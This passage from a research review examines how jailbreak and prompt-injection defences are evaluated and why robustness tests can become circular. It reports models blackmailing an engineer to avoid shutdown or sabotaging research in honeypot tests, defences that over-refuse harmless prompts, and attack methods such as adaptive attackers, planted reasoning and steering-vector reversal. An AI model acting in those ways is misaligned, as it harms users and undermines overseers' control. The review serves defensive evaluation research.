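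*DARWIN*, by Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), is better evidence that protection can spread. The researchers trained a guard, a separate model that labels each prompt safe or unsafe before the chat model answers. An automated attacker built up a pool of strategies for disguising harmful requests. It gathered new strategies from public sources, combined and altered old ones, and kept those that worked on a test model. As the pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, the guard trained on new attacks.

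To test transfer, Qi, Wu and colleagues kept some attack families out of training, grouped by how the attacks work rather than by their wording. They applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests, also kept out of training. They then used a similarity filter and manual checks to remove anything that closely resembled the training data.

The share of attacks from the excluded families that got past the guard fell from 54% when the training pool held 50 strategies to 26% when it held 200. A comparison guard that trained on a fixed pool of 50 let through 49%, so more training on the same strategies accounts for little of the improvement. A third guard let through 38%. Its training pool also grew, but the attacker didn't use the guard's responses to decide how to develop the pool. Both a wider range of attacks and attacks aimed at the guard's current weaknesses therefore seem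 to help.

A comparison by Qi, Wu and colleagues on nine public collections of harmful prompts supports the same conclusion. They kept the amount of training data the same and varied how they produced it.

| Source of training attacks | Harmful prompts the guard detected |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, made with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, same 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, same 200 strategies | 92.5% |
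| New attacks each round, growing pool without guard feedback | 91.7% |
| New attacks each round, growing pool with guard feedback | 95.0% |

With the same 200 strategies, generating new attacks against the current guard raised detection by 2.9 points compared with using a fixed dataset. Letting the pool of strategies develop in response to the guard added another 2.5 points.

*DARWIN* and the AlphaSteer experiment are hard to compare directly. AlphaSteer's training grew from one attack family to three, while the guard in *DARWIN* began with 50 strategies, so variety may help only when there is a lot of it. A guard also has a simpler task than a chat model, since it only has to label a prompt.

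Even the best guard missed about a quarter of the excluded attacks, and nobody had adapted those attacks to it. Training a model against an attacker that improves alongside it also gives no assurance against other attackers. Two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, had trained chat models this way. DARWIN's attacker broke the four released models from those projects on 92% to 100% of harmful requests, with at most 60 attempts per request.

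### Training for the same behaviour with and without an attack

Another approach, consistency training, teaches the model to ignore the wrapper. Developers pair a clean prompt with a wrapped version and train the model to behave the same way on both. If the bookshop's assistant refuses a plain request for an ending, it should also refuse when the request comes with a story about an editor. Developers don't have to write ideal answers, because the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt is the target. For the same reason, the method can't correct the model's behaviour on a prompt it already handles badly without a wrapper.

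There are two versions. The output version trains the model to give its original reply to the clean prompt when it receives the wrapped one. The activation version instead compares internal states at the tokens that end both prompts, usually the markers just before the assistant's reply. If h is the state of the model in training and h₀ the state of the original model, it minimises

Σ over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

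Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that training models to give consistent outputs protected them better against jailbreaks than training them to have consistent internal activations, but the activation method hardly changed how often models refused harmless requests. They had expected the activation method to work better, and say they were wrong.

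Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared the two versions on five models that reason before answering. They tested each defence first on fixed attacks and then on an adaptive attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to break that particular defended model. These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-8B:

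| Test | No defence | Activation version | Output version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, three fixed sets | 45.4–73.9% | 0.7–2.7% | 0.4–4.0% |
| Prompt injection, adaptive attacker | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Jailbreaks, fixed set | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Jailbreaks, adaptive attacker | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Both versions block almost all fixed prompt injections, including those in SEP, a benchmark that Shah and colleagues never used in training. On SEP, the attack success rate fell from 73.9% to 2.7% with the activation version and to 4.0% with the output version, so the protection carried over to unfamiliar test prompts. But the adaptive attacker defeated the output version nearly as often as the undefended model.

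Part of that difference comes from the number of attempts. The adaptive attacker had eight tries at each example and needed only one success, whereas the fixed tests counted each attempt separately. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, which both kinds of test used, fixed attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against the activation version and 2.5% against the output version. At those rates, eight independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 5% and 18% of examples. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 59% and 94%, so most of the increase came from adapting the attack.

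On Gemma-4-E4B, the adaptive attacker still succeeded on at least 96% of prompt-injection examples against both versions of the defence. On GPT-OSS-20B, a developer who relied on the three fixed sets would have chosen the output version, which did better on all of them. But the adaptive attacker succeeded on 57% of examples against that version, compared with 37% against the activation version.

The defences held up much better against adaptive jailbreaks than against prompt injection. With the activation version, the attacker succeeded on at most 1% of requests for three of the five models, but on 14% and 33% for the other two. However, this attacker started from examples made with PAIR, the method that had also produced the training pairs, so it may have spent most of its effort near attacks the models had already learned to resist. This would fit the weaker results on prompt injection,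 where the attacker's starting examples covered several kinds of trick but the training attacks covered only two.

Shah and colleagues also tested a quite different kind of attack. They replaced a defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that already contained a decision to comply, then let the defended model write the final answer. With the activation version of the defense, every model still refused at least 98% of the time, while with the output version, models often followed the planted reasoning. This is evidence that the activation version's protection transfers to an attack unlike those in training, and it suggests that its refusals depend on more than the first few tokens.

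Part of what a model learns from the activation version seems to be a simple shift in its internal state. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference in internal state between the defended and undefended versions of Qwen3-8B to get a single direction. Adding enough of it to the undefended model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply with most of them. Moderate amounts caused few refusals of harmless requests. The effect was clean in both directions on only two of the five models. Where it does hold, anyone who can alter the model's internal states can undo the defence with one vector, the kind of reversal West and Aydin warn about.

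### Learning what attacks look like

Suppose every successful trick on the bookshop's list happens to contain the word "editor". The assistant could then do as well in training by refusing every prompt with that word as by understanding why the requests are wrong. That rule would make it refuse a customer who asks which editor worked on a novel, and wouldn't stop an attacker who mentions a translator instead.

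Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for rules like this in defences against prompt injection. They tested StruQ and SecAlign, which train the model itself, on Llama 3 and Mistral models. They also tested five external filters. All their test prompts were harmless, so any rejection was a mistake. They built three datasets to test for three false cues: where text appears in a prompt, which words it contains and what its topic is.

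In training, a model is likely to learn a surface feature of the prompts instead of their intent if the feature predicts the label "attack" nearly as well and is easier to detect. Li and colleagues explain this with a stronger claim, that a surface feature can carry far more information about the label than intent does. That can't be literally true if the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label completely.

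The position test put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Injected instructions often come late in a prompt, so a defence might train a model to ignore whatever comes second. With SecAlign, Mistral gave no usable answer to 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With StruQ, Llama 3 failed on 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. Li and colleagues call these failures refusals, but they counted any response from which they couldn't extract an answer as a refusal.

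The Llama 3 result has another possible explanation. Its second question appeared in a separate part of the prompt labelled as input, and StruQ trains models to give instructions priority over material in that part. Ignoring a question there is close to the defence's intended behaviour, although the system prompt asked for both answers. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the same part, so the Mistral result is better evidence of a false cue. In a further test with five questions per prompt, the undefended Mistral model kept answering throughout, while the version with StruQ answered far fewer of the questions after the first.

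The trigger-word test used 113 harmless prompts containing three words that are common in attacks. ProtectAIv2, an external filter, rejected 53.9% of these prompts, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless ones. LakeraGuard, another external filter, rejected 58.5%, compared with 9.1%. But the two sets of prompts differ in more than the trigger words. When Li and colleagues removed those words from the 113 prompts, ProtectAIv2's rejection rate fell by 30 percentage points and LakeraGuard's by only 11, so something else about the prompts must explain most of LakeraGuard's mistakes.

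The four models trained with StruQ or SecAlign were less sensitive to trigger words than ProtectAIv2. Three rejected 12% to 16% of the prompts, compared with 7.1% for undefended Llama 3 and 2.7% for undefended Mistral. The fourth, Mistral with SecAlign, rejected none.

For the topic test, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, which have little in common with the defences' training data. They report losses of up to 40%. The largest average fall across the three benchmarks was 18.8 percentage points, from 31.6% to 12.8%, for Llama 3 with StruQ.

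Unfamiliar topics may not be the cause, because the topic test may be measuring the position effect again. For three of the four defended models, its average accuracy is the same, apart from rounding, as in the test with two questions per prompt. On first questions alone, StruQ reduced Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU from 68% to 60% and Mistral's from 45.5% to 29.9%. So these defences can reduce accuracy even when a question comes first, but the study doesn't separate the effect of topic from other causes. Llama 3 also wrote shorter answers with StruQ, so the defence may have cut its reasoning short.

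Reliance on surface patterns plausibly explains why some defences fail against new attacks, since a defence that rejects text for looking like an attack can miss an attack that looks ordinary. Li and colleagues didn't show this, because they used only harmless prompts.

One remedy is to train on harmless prompts that look like attacks, so that appearance no longer predicts the right answer. Qi, Wu and colleagues did this by having their attacker disguise harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones. The resulting guard accepted 80% of the harmless requests in a set designed to test for over-refusal, compared with 59% for a guard trained without the disguised harmless examples and 25% for one trained without any harmless examples. These last two guards caught more harmful prompts, so they would have scored higher on a test made up entirely of attacks, even though they were worse at recognising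 harmless requests.

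## How a robustness test becomes circular

A model that has learned only what known attacks look like will do well on a test made of known attacks, and so will a model that can resist almost any attack. If attacks succeed 2% of the time against both, a developer can't tell from that figure which of the two they have.

We can state the objection as a change in odds. Call a model "fitted" if it handles known attacks well and new ones badly. Then a low attack success rate changes the odds that a model is robust and not merely fitted as follows:

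new odds of "robust" = old odds × P(low rate | robust) / P(low rate | fitted)

A low rate is therefore evidence of robustness only if a fitted model would probably have scored worse. Suppose a robust model has a 95% chance of passing some test and a fitted model has a 90% chance. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is robust rather than fitted by about 1.06, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. If the fitted model had only a 10% chance of passing, a pass would multiply those odds by 9.5.

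An evaluation is circular when its items resemble what developers trained the model to pass so closely that the result is largely fixed in advance. It can still be good evidence for a narrower claim, such as that the model resists the attacks it was tested on. But developers usually want to claim broader robustness, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that current robustness evaluations "fall short and yield misleading results".

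### A reported rate of 4.9%

Suppose the bookshop's developers test their assistant with 1,000 attack prompts. Of these, 950 come from attack families that they used in training, and 50 come from new families. The known families succeed 2% of the time and the new ones 60% of the time. The developers report an attack success rate of

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%

An attacker who picks a new family of attacks succeeds on 60% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

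Now suppose the developers have a second assistant, against which every attack family succeeds 5% of the time. Its reported rate is 5.0%, so it ranks slightly below the first assistant, although a new family is twelve times as likely to work on the first. Training the first assistant further on known attacks would widen the gap in reported rates. If that training cut the success rate of known families from 2% to 1%, the first assistant's reported rate would fall to just under 4%, but a new family would still succeed 60% of the time.

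In this example, the developers could find the problem by reporting each family separately, because 30 of the 49 successful attacks came from the 50 new prompts. If all 1,000 prompts came from known families, they would see nothing wrong. Readers of published results are often in a worse position. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that benchmark designers choose attacks without a shared scheme for stating what their benchmarks cover.

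### How a test comes to favour a fitted model

The most obvious way a robustness test becomes circular is that the same prompts appear in training and in the test, which can happen by accident. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, many of them short and repetitive. Researchers often test on a smaller selection, sometimes only 40 prompts, and many don't record how they chose it. Another team may then train on prompts that it later uses as a test. Beyer and colleagues show that a model looks more robust when researchers test it on the data they used for adversarial training, or on similar data. They want each dataset to come with fixed, separate parts for training and testing.

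Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem if the remaining prompts work in the same way. The bookshop's developers could write 1,000 stories about a novelist's editor, train on 800 and test on the other 200. The assistant would never have seen the test prompts, but it could still pass by refusing everything that mentions an editor. Such a test can't show how well the protection extends to other families of attack, and in the AlphaSteer experiment little of it did. *DoubtProbe* (2026) warns that guards trained on collected attacks may do well on similar ones but lag behind new patterns.

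Using one language model to write both the training attacks and the test attacks has a similar effect. A model that writes 1,000 attacks for training and later 200 for the test will probably repeat the same kinds of stories, at a similar length and in a similar tone. The assistant can learn these patterns, which another attacker's prompts wouldn't share.

A test can also become circular when developers use the same judge in training and in the test. Suppose a judge counts any reply that opens with an apology as a refusal. If developers use its verdicts as the reward in training, the assistant may learn to apologise and then give away the ending. If they then test that assistant with the same judge, they will report an attack success rate of 0%. This is over-optimisation of a reward model, and the test can't reveal it because it relies on the same faulty judge.

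A different judge removes this connection but may be no more accurate. In a human audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model judges did no better on average than a coin flip under the conditions that robustness tests create. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that the choice of judge also affects how much a defence appears to improve robustness.

Developers can fit a defence to a benchmark without training on it, by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose they build 20 versions of a defence, each of which lets through 10% of attacks, and test each on 100 prompts. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the 20 will let through only about 5% in the test. Publishing that figure would understate the true rate by half. Versions of one defence often fail on the same prompts, which reduces the effect of luck. But choosing the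 best scorer also favours versions that happen to suit the attack families in the benchmark, and fresh prompts from the same families wouldn't reveal that.

Public collections also contain many prompts that people kept because they worked on older models. Suppose 10% of all possible tricks work on an old assistant and 10% work on a new one, but whether a trick works on one is unrelated to whether it works on the other. A tester who collects only tricks that work on the old assistant will measure a success rate of 100% against it and about 10% against the new one. The new assistant will look ten times as robust, though the two are equally easy to trick. Collecting only tricks that work on the new assistant would reverse the result.

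### Training on near-copies of the test

The clearest example of circularity comes from research on misconduct by models that no attacker is trying to jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in staged dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its own models.

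Their main tests were honeypots, staged situations in which a model has a goal and sees an unethical way to achieve it. They averaged the rate of misconduct over three of these, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

They began by training directly for the test. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure as the honeypots, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Surprisingly, this reduced the rate only to 15%.

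They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts still declined the bait, but now tended to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%, and training on a set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

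Finally, they built a much smaller dataset that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, a user asks for advice on a dilemma, and the assistant has no decision of its own to make. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

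| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look equally good on the honeypots alone. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the experimental models. Training on near-copies of the honeypots did not reduce misconduct on held-out measures like this one. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

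A low honeypot score was weak evidence that the model trained on near-copies of the test would behave well elsewhere, because practice on that kind of dilemma could produce the score. The same score was better evidence for the model trained on advice, which had to apply what it had learned to a new kind of situation.

Training data that looks different from the test doesn't automatically improve behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting of the advice, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the replies, but it was easier to believe because the training data differed from the test.

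Two other kinds of training unlike the test also helped. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, a better result than OpenAI got from its own documents about well-behaved AIs. Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations and used more varied opening instructions. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the honeypots.

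Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. After training on the artificial honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were never trained on the honeypots. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the released models also differ in other ways.

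The advice dataset was not entirely independent of the honeypots either. Kutasov and colleagues started from a description of the behaviour that worried them, and they say that trying many versions of their datasets was one of the most important parts of the work. The honeypot scores therefore probably influenced which version they kept, so the wider assessment is better evidence. But Anthropic built that assessment too, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that it covers a limited set of failures. The experiment shows that a test can become circular in this way, but the size of the effect could be quite different for jailbreaks.

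### Filters on familiar and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models like DARWIN's for the same problem, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, labelling 91.0% of them correctly, but it labelled only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly.

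The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain the 57-point fall. But the new prompts may also have been harder. They put requests in professional settings such as research or security testing, while many public prompts ask for something plainly harmful. Young acknowledges that writing the prompts for the study may have favoured attack styles expected to work, and that the results can't prove Qwen3Guard had trained on the public prompts.

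Some of the labels are also doubtful, so a guard may be right to let through some prompts labeled as attacks. In one, the user asks how a company would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and in another, a customer whose grandmother has died asks to return a purchase late.

Young overstates the results in concluding that all the models did substantially worse on new attacks. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, but only ten of the new ones were, so a guard that lets almost everything through scores much better on the public set. The score of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. The totals do imply a real fall for Qwen3Guard, from catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts to about a third of the harmful new ones.

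Young also argues that a guard should be judged mainly by how well it generalises, not by its overall accuracy. By that measure the best guard was Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose score fell only from 56.2% to 49.7% on new attacks. But a guard that guessed at random would have no gap, so a small gap is worth having only if the guard also does well on new attacks.

A cleaner comparison would use the same prompts as both familiar and unfamiliar ones, to keep their difficulty the same. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) came close to this. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal states, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets.

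The usual test uses new prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. On this test, a classifier using Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.997. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Fomin then trained the classifier on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The score fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. With three other language models, the score fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

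The effect of leaving a dataset out of the classifier's training varied widely. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. These comparisons are approximate because the two tests drew somewhat different samples from each dataset.

Many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. Another classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time, but this doesn't prove that the original classifiers used this shortcut. When Fomin removed 14 features that appeared to depend on particular datasets, the score hardly changed, and Fomin doesn't claim that those features caused the gap. Fomin also points out that leaving out a dataset doesn't measure robustness against an attacker who adapts. A classifier with no gap could still fail against such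 an attacker.

### When alignment and robustness scores rise together

A test of whether more aligned models are more robust can also be circular. Suppose five assistants can't recognise harm, and refuse 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of prompts at random. A tester measures alignment as the share of plainly harmful requests each assistant refuses, and robustness as the share of jailbreak prompts it refuses. Apart from chance variation, each assistant's two scores are equal, so measured alignment and robustness correlate perfectly. A test with harmless requests would show that the "most aligned" assistant refuses 90% of those too.

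Shared training data can also make alignment and robustness scores correlate. If one company trains its model on a large collection of harmful requests and known jailbreaks, and another company doesn't, the first model will probably do better on both kinds of test. The correlation would come from the collection, and it wouldn't show that alignment had made the model robust.

To avoid circularity, researchers would need a measure of alignment that doesn't reward refusing, and attacks from families that none of the models had trained on. They would also need to compare models that refuse harmless requests about equally often. OpenAI's study of beneficial traits partly addressed refusals by comparing its two models on prompts that both answered.

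### What a score of 99.6% shows

A method called SIRL illustrates how difficult even an impressive result can be to interpret. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, trained models to trust their own confidence. They measured confidence by entropy, which for each token is

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where the sum covers every token v that could come next. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. In four models, safe refusals had lower average entropy than harmful answers. Shen and colleagues took about 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, had the model write four answers to each, and rewarded the answers with lower entropy. Most of these were refusals.

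They then put 100 harmful requests through 20 published attack methods. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B resisted 99.6% of the attacks on average, up from about 82%. It also did at least as well as before on math and coding tests.

The training didn't use the 20 attacks, so this test isn't circular in the most obvious way. The result is evidence that training without jailbreak prompts can protect a model against many known jailbreaks. The choice of reward also mattered in two other models, where rewarding low entropy raised resistance to about 99%, while random rewards barely changed it.

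Shen and colleagues go further and interpret low entropy as a sign that models "know" when they should refuse. But refusals are mostly stock phrases, which are easy to predict whatever a model knows about harm. The training may just have made the model refuse anything that resembles a harmful request. Such a model would also score close to 100%, since the test counts refusals as successes, so the score can't show which explanation is right. Mathematics and coding questions do little to settle this because they rarely look harmful. Shen and colleagues say that too much of this training can cause over-refusal, but they report no benchmark designed to measure it.

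They also stopped training after 30 steps because that gave the best balance between safety and ability in their results. This is a mild case of choosing a defence by its score, though the same stopping point worked for all four models.

The 99.6% also depends on which model the attacks were generated against. Shen and colleagues generated them against Llama-3.1-8B and used the same prompts on Qwen. When they ran one of the methods, a random search for effective wording, directly against the defended models, both Llama models still resisted every attack, but the two Qwen models resisted only 71% to 89%. So the 99.6% measures resistance to 20 known methods, mostly using prompts prepared for another model.

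### The case for testing with known attacks

Defenders of these tests reply that many real attackers are not inventive. A person who wants a forbidden answer can copy a prompt from a forum, and will often give up if it fails. If 95% of the people who try to trick the bookshop's assistant use known families, then 4.9% is an accurate forecast of the overall success rate. If known attacks had worked 20% of the time before the developers trained against them, that rate would have been 22%, so the training would have prevented more than three quarters of successful attacks.

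The strength of this reply depends on how often real attackers reuse known attacks, which none of these studies measures. The rate of reuse can also change, because attackers have a reason to look for new prompts when old ones stop working, and anyone who finds one can publish it. The bookshop's 4.9% may be accurate for casual customers this month but badly wrong for a determined attacker.

Tests with known attacks are also useful because a failure is conclusive. If the judge correctly scores a published attack as successful, the model isn't robust against that attack, however closely the test resembles its training. A developer can run such a test with little effort before running a more demanding one, and repeat it after every update to check that old weaknesses haven't returned.

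A narrow test is also appropriate for a narrow claim. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak. If customers are using the editor story to get endings from the bookshop's assistant, the developers can train it on some versions of that story and test it on others. A good result supports the claim that they have fixed that specific weakness.

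Kutasov and colleagues didn't want to treat blackmail this way because they saw it as a symptom of a much broader fault, which training on the test would probably leave in place. Similarly, if a jailbreak worked because the assistant had never learned the general rule against giving away endings, training on that jailbreak would probably not teach it the rule.

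## Held-out attacks and matched controls

To claim that a model resists more than a list of known attacks, developers need a test that a model fitted only to those attacks would probably fail. They can test the same model under two conditions, or compare it with another model that differs in one respect. If everything else stays the same, the comparison can rule out a particular explanation for a good score.

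### Leaving out whole attack families

Suppose the bookshop's developers have collected prompts from eight attack families. They train the assistant on five and keep the other three for testing. In the test, they vary only the attack family and keep the assistant, the novels and the judge the same. If the assistant resists the seen and unseen families equally well, the developers can reject the idea that it learned only what its training attacks look like.

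We can measure how much of the protection carried over with a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = fall in success rate on unseen families / fall in success rate on seen families

For example, suppose every attack family worked 40% of the time before training, and that after training the seen families work 5% of the time and the unseen ones 35%. The ratio is (40 − 35)/(40 − 5), or 0.14, so about a seventh of the protection carried over. A ratio of 1 would mean all of it carried over, and a negative ratio would mean training had made unseen attacks more effective.

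Training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples is close to training on prefilling. It cut the success rate of five-token prefilling by 39.3 points and that of GCG, which wasn't in the training, by 18.1 points on one benchmark. If we count prefilling as seen and GCG as unseen, the ratio of the unseen drop to the seen drop is 0.46.

The ratio can mislead when the families start at different success rates. If an unseen family worked only 10% of the time at first, its success rate can't fall by more than 10 points, so even complete protection would give a ratio of 0.29 in the bookshop example. Developers should choose families that start at similar success rates, or compare proportional falls.

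A model that refuses everything would also get an excellent ratio. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on nine attacks, six of which were absent from training. One defence was ordinary fine-tuning of a Llama 3.1 model on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The model's rejection rate for attacks rose from 87.47% to 98.68%, but it accepted only 4.40% of ordinary harmless prompts. Its score on MMLU fell from 53% to 24%, about what guessing among four answers would give. A test made up only of attacks would not have shown that the fine-tuning had broken the model.

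### Deciding what counts as a separate family

Attacks with different names can belong to the same family, so a list of attacks may be less varied than it looks. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), researchers applied 12 attacks to 808 harmful requests and trained a defence on half of the requests and five of the attacks. Splitting both ways lets researchers test new requests and new attacks separately. The team left one attack out of training because its structure was the most unusual, and six others because the method needs the original request to appear intact in the prompt. Five of those six are variations on a single persuasion technique, so the seven unseen attacks amount to about three families.

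*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the held-out family, with no false alarms. It may have learned to recognise any attempt to extract the instructions, but the families may also be very similar. They are named after the tools or papers they came from, and attacks from different tools can work in much the same way. A simple check would be to repeat the test with a filter that only matches words. If the filter transfers equally well, the families have too much in common for the test to be demanding.

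The choice of attack family can reverse the ranking of two defences. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a guard model let through 3% of attacks from a genetic search, which builds new prompts from earlier ones that did well. A prompt that primes the model to refuse let through 75%. When a language model wrote the attacks, the guard let through about 19% and the priming prompt 7%. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per request and the language model 24, so the two families' success rates aren't directly comparable. But the guard did worse against the language model, which made far fewer attempts, so the number of attempts can't explain its result.

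### Splitting attacks by date

Developers don't need to define attack families if they train on attacks from before a certain date and test on later ones. This is closer to what happens in practice, since a defence always faces attacks that appeared after its training.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 and trained a jailbreak detector on the first month. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

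The later figure probably understates how often the detector missed jailbreaks that were actually new. Some of the data simulates daily traffic by sampling prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website according to their votes, so popular old jailbreaks keep reappearing. If only one in five of the later jailbreaks was new, and the detector still missed 0.2% of the old ones, it would have to miss about 27% of the new ones to reach 5.5% overall.

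Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, which suggests that most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so the results don't show how well it would work against someone trying to evade it.

### Secret test sets and closed models

A benchmark's designers can also keep its attack prompts secret, or sealed. If they succeed, nobody can have trained on those exact prompts, but sealing doesn't make the attacks new. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* builds its unpublished attack prompts from known methods and from requests in a public practice set. A developer who trained on the same methods could still have produced a fitted model.

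A sealed set of prompts may also stay sealed for only one test, because a company can keep the prompts that testers send to a model on its servers. MLCommons left closed models out of this version partly for that reason. With open models, it could control who stored the prompts.

It is very hard for outsiders to prove that a closed model's training data didn't include an attack family. They can't search the data, and even the company might struggle to rule the attack out, because the same trick can appear in thousands of wordings. The first stage of training may also have included research papers and forum posts that describe the attack.

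The best evidence would come from an attack family invented after the company had finalized the version being tested. Even this isn't conclusive, since a new attack may combine old tricks. When testers can't check whether the model was exposed to a family, they should say they know of no exposure instead of calling the family unseen.

### Exposing a model to the benchmark on purpose

Researchers can measure how much training on a benchmark helps even when they cannot find out whether a particular model was trained on it. They take an older model, train a copy on the benchmark, and compare the copy with the original on the same test. The two models differ only in their exposure to the benchmark. If exposure helps only a little, it is unlikely to explain a large lead by newer models.

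Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, tried this with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests from early 2024. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on HarmBench and attacked the original and fine-tuned models with 13 methods. They also built a second set of harmful requests, and used filters for wording and meaning to keep its overlap with HarmBench small. These are the average attack success rates, with two newer models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for comparison:

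| Requests | Older models | Older models after fine-tuning | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.0% | 32.1% | 19.8% |
| New set | 58.7% | 32.6% | 22.8% |

Fine-tuning reduced the success rate by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new requests. About 94% of the protection carried over, so the fine-tuned models had not just memorised which HarmBench requests to refuse.

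But Xu and colleagues changed only the requests and used the same 13 attack methods on both sets, so the experiment doesn't test whether protection carries over to new attack families. It answers the narrow circularity objection, that a model may have learned the particular requests in a test, but not the broader one, that it may have learned the kinds of attack.

The meaning of the result also depends on the fine-tuning data. Xu and colleagues say they trained the models "directly on HarmBench", but don't specify whether this included any attack prompts. If they used only plain requests with refusals, all 13 attack methods were new to the fine-tuned models, and the fall is good evidence that learning to refuse plain requests protects against disguised ones. If they included prompts made with the 13 methods, the models had already been trained on every attack method in the test.

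Two controls are missing. A copy fine-tuned on the same amount of neutral text would show whether the benchmark data caused the change. A test with harmless requests would show whether the fine-tuned models had just become more likely to refuse requests of any kind, as Obidov and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama did.

The published figures also seem to contain a copying error. The results for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench and the fine-tuned Qwen on the new requests are identical for all 13 attacks. If we leave out both sets, Qwen's average on HarmBench fell by 20 points and Mistral's on the new requests by 18. These falls are still large but smaller than the reported averages.

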